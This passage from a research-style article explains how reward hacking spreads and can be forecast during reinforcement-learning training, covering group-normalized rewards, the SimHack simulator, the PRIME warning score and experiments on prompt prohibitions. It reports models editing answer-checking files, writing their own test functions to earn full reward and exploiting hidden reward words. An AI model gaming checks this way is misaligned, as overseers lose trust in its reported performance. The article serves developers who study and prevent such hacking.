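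A single hack can matter because many training methods score each rollout relative to others on the same task, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts fail and earn 0, while the hack earns 1. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the hack scores about 3.9. If seven honest solutions had also earned 1, they and the hack would each score only 1. Training on the high score makes the hack more likely, so the next batches contain more hacks and the growth compounds.

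Prime Intellect concludes that above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling saves three to five steps, and that no frequency is low enough to be safe. The first conclusion fits the three most common words but fails badly for "Tuesday", which it would have put at about step 35 at the latest. The rare frequencies are also uncertain, because all six percentages match whole counts out of 640 stories, and if that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared only once and "copper" twice. The two words also differ in that "copper" fits easily into a forest story, while "Tuesday" pushed the model toward different stories. For example, the word "iron" became 20 percentage points more common.

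The second conclusion needs a qualification because training runs are finite. With 100 steps and a batch of 128, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would appear in only about 1% of runs. But a developer can't measure a rate that low by sampling a few hundred answers, so an exploit that never appeared in the sample may still spread.

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to solve number puzzles but could also edit the file that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% were cheats. After this training, their measured cheating rate was still almost zero, but after reinforcement learning two of them cheated on more than 80% of puzzles. In tests with three smaller models, those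 that had seen a larger share of cheats generally began cheating earlier. One Llama model never began cheating, even after training on such examples.

### Task difficulty and links with real success

Prime Intellect also changed how it scored the visible task while keeping the hidden word, "silver", the same. The model had to write about a topic such as exercise while meeting up to nine requirements, for instance avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences.

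| Scoring of the visible task | What happened to the visible reward | Steps to half |
|---|---|---:|
| Meet every requirement or earn nothing | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one requirement is enough | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

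Hacking took over soonest when the visible task was impossible or trivial. In both cases, all rollouts earn about the same visible reward, so they differ mainly in the hidden word. When the task is moderately difficult, rollouts also differ in visible reward, so training can reinforce better performance on the task.

An attempted fix can backfire for the same reason. When the company banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the model hacked more readily. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the ban limited the visible reward, and adding "silver" became an easier way to gain reward.

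When a hack takes off may also depend on how often it appears in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a bonus for habits such as praising its own answer. The hack took off between step 68 and step 478 in six runs, and never took off in two further settings. Across the six runs, the rarer the habit was in successful answers relative to unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, the later it tended to take off. On instruction-following tasks, self-praise was clearly less common in successful answers and took off at step 478, while certain favored words were slightly more common in successful answers and took off at step 116. But on health questions, one habit that was slightly less common in successful answers still took off at step 91. The pattern is only a tendency across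 six runs examined afterwards, and nobody has used it to forecast a new run.

### Simulating a run before starting it

These factors interact, so a rule based on one of them will often be wrong. *SimHack*, by researchers at Google and the University of Illinois, instead simulates the whole run. It uses four stages to predict the onset, which is when hacks first reach half of the rollouts.

1. **State.** For every training task, the simulator stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack, or something else. The researchers estimate these by sampling the model before training.
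2. **Sampling.** The planned training recipe determines which tasks come next and how many rollouts each gets. The simulator draws that many outcomes at random from the stored probabilities.
3. **Update.** The simulator changes the probabilities for all tasks, according to which outcomes it drew and how much reward they earned.
4. **Simulation.** It repeats sampling and updating until the planned end of the run, then starts again from the same state. A hundred repetitions give a hundred possible onset steps.

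In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\,S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes. The multiplier $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing habits, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Suppose a task has probabilities of 60% correct, 1% hack and 39% other. If the multipliers are 1.1, 1.5 and 0.9, and $\beta$ adds 0.005 to the hack, the new values are 0.66, 0.02 and 0.351. Dividing by their sum gives 64%, 1.9% and 34%. On a task where the model had never hacked, multiplication alone would leave the probability at zero, but the same addition raises it to about 0.5%. This is how the simulator represents a hack that spreads from one task to another.

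The researchers collected 325 real runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19 million rollouts. The models solved programming problems that had one of two loopholes. In the main loophole, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the function.

The researchers fitted the simulator's update rule to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all under a single recipe. They then tested the simulator on a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes that differed in task order, number of rollouts or learning rate. One of the eight was the original recipe. Each recipe had ten real runs, which the researchers kept out of the fitting.

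| Forecast | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

An error of 11.3% means that if the true median is step 200, the forecast is off by about 23 steps. The rank correlation would be 1 if the forecast put all eight recipes in the right order.

The simulation could predict onset better than real runs because the comparison used only five of the ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five. Onset varies so much between identical runs that five give a rough estimate. With a hundred simulated runs, much less of the error comes from chance. More real runs would narrow the gap.

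On one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero. *SimHack* records the last step as the onset when hacking never reaches half, and under this recipe it probably rarely did. Excluding this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, and the simulator still has the lower error on six of the remaining seven recipes.

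A simulated distribution is easy to convert into an entry on a failure list. If 30 of 100 simulated runs reach onset before step 200, the entry gets a probability of 30%. It is less clear whether such probabilities are reliable. When the researchers scored forecasts of the 20th percentile, an early estimate that a cautious team might plan around, the simulator's forecasts were only slightly better than those based on five real runs.

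The researchers also used the simulator to pick four task orders for which it predicted hacking would start late, then trained real models with them. Hacking started 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders. This is the study's best evidence because the forecast was made before training and determined which orders were used. But the standard orders included one that put easy tasks first, which brought hacking on early, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. The chosen orders also delayed hacking but did not prevent it, so a developer benefits only if it stops the run or closes the loophole before hacking starts.

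### Does starting frequency predict onset?

*SimHack* reports that a model with a higher starting rate of hacking can take longer to reach onset. This seems to contradict Prime Intellect, but the two studies made different comparisons. Prime Intellect kept the model and the recipe the same and changed only the rewarded word. *SimHack* compared different starting models, and also showed that the same starting model can reach onset at very different times if the recipe changes. For example, raising the number of rollouts per task tended to bring onset forward, as expected, because more rollouts make a rare hack more likely to appear.

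Both findings can be true, because starting frequency is a useful guide when everything else is equal but a poor one for comparing two models or two recipes. The simulator still relies on starting frequencies, but it needs one for each task.

Measuring them takes a lot of compute. For the main loophole, the researchers sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems, or about a million in all, roughly 17 times as many as in an average training run in their dataset. They estimate that the ten small reference runs took 133 GPU-hours in total and that one run of the larger model takes 49, but they don't report the GPU time for this sampling. The method is therefore useful mainly to a team that wants to compare many recipes for the same starting model.

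### A warning signal during training

A developer can also update its forecast during the run. The simplest signal is the current share of hacks, but by the time it rises, the takeover may be close. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for an earlier signal, which they call PRIME (unrelated to Prime Intellect).

The researchers trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on tasks with incomplete tests and three known exploits. At intervals, they showed it a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and, if it would pass without solving the task, how. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of cheating solutions for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

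The model first became good at judging correctness, around step 27, then at predicting the test's verdict, around step 47, and then at explaining the exploit, around step 103. Sustained hacking, defined here as at least a quarter of rollouts being hacks at two checks in a row, began around step 164. *SimHack* uses a higher threshold of half.

| PRIME score | Time until sustained hacking |
|---:|---|
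| About 0.15 | More than 60 steps |
| About 0.35 | Within about 40 steps |
| About 0.55 | Within about 20 steps |

The score gave information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not. Among 200 saved versions of the model from before the onset, those that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

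However, Beigi and colleagues derived these thresholds from the same kind of runs the thresholds describe, so a team would have to set its own and test them on new runs. The score also measures what a model can explain, which sometimes differs from what it does. The highest-scoring model they compared, an instruction-tuned Llama model at 0.82, hacked less than other instruction-tuned models.

The same gap appeared when they switched a hacking model to a reward based on complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but its score stayed at about 0.73, so a developer watching the score would have seen a false alarm. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164, so the high score was still a sign of how easily the model could relapse.

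### What a forecaster needs to know already

All these methods work only if someone has already identified the exploit. The simulator learns from reference runs in which a program has labeled every rollout, so the forecast cannot include an exploit that the program misses. Developers still have to find unknown exploits through the searches they run beforehand.

The labels also depend on how a hack is defined. *SimHack* counts a correct solution as a hack if the model also wrote itself inadequate tests, because that shows an intention to cheat. A stricter definition would lower the hack rate and move the onset. The studies also define onset differently, so their step numbers are not comparable.

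Reference runs must use the same environment and the same pool of tasks as the run being forecast. A company that rebuilds its environments, as Anthropic did in 2026, would need new reference runs. These runs are affordable only with small models, which may not find the exploit. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up hacking 8% of the time, while one with 14 billion reached 65%. A simulator fitted to the smaller model might have predicted that the larger one would never reach onset.

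*SimHack* succeeded in going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but both models learned the exploit. No published test covers a jump to a leading model, or a run in which a monitor cancels the reward for detected hacks, as Xiaomi's did. The sudden changes Pan and colleagues observed are a good reason not to assume the method would still work.

### Whether naming a failure encourages it

Describing a failure might make it more likely if the model sees the description. Prime Intellect found some evidence for this when it added instructions to the prompt while secretly rewarding the word "silver". The table gives the step at which hacking took off.

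| Added instruction | 1-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colors | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimize for any scoring pattern | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

Both models hacked earlier with the ban. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, and that such small models handle "do not" poorly. This is plausible, because a higher starting frequency would speed up the hack. But the company reports only one figure per condition, and the smaller model also hacked 13 steps earlier when given permission to optimize, which names no metal. That difference is as large as the ban's effect in the larger model, so some of the differences may be chance. Measuring how often "silver" appeared under each prompt before training would test the explanation.

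Other studies found that prohibitions help, though not enough. When Khalifa and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter model not to modify the tests, cheating fell below 20%, but real performance also fell sharply. Under the stricter wording, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models tested, but never to zero. Those models were already trained, so the result is weak evidence of what a prohibition does during training.

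Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters prompts that described known exploits. Forbidding the exploits delayed hacking and reduced it modestly. Every version of the prompt described the exploits, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether not mentioning them would have worked better.

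A second experiment in the same study is more relevant to a published failure list. The researchers trained models on invented documents that described the exploits and condemned them. The models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, even though their prompts no longer mentioned hacking. They had apparently learned from the documents which exploits were possible, and the condemnation did not stop them from using those exploits.

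This is a reason to keep a detailed failure list out of prompts and training data. The list is still worth writing because the people who check the logs need it, even though the model does not. A team that wants to put a warning in the prompt can first compare short runs with and without the warning, counting both hacks and honest solutions.
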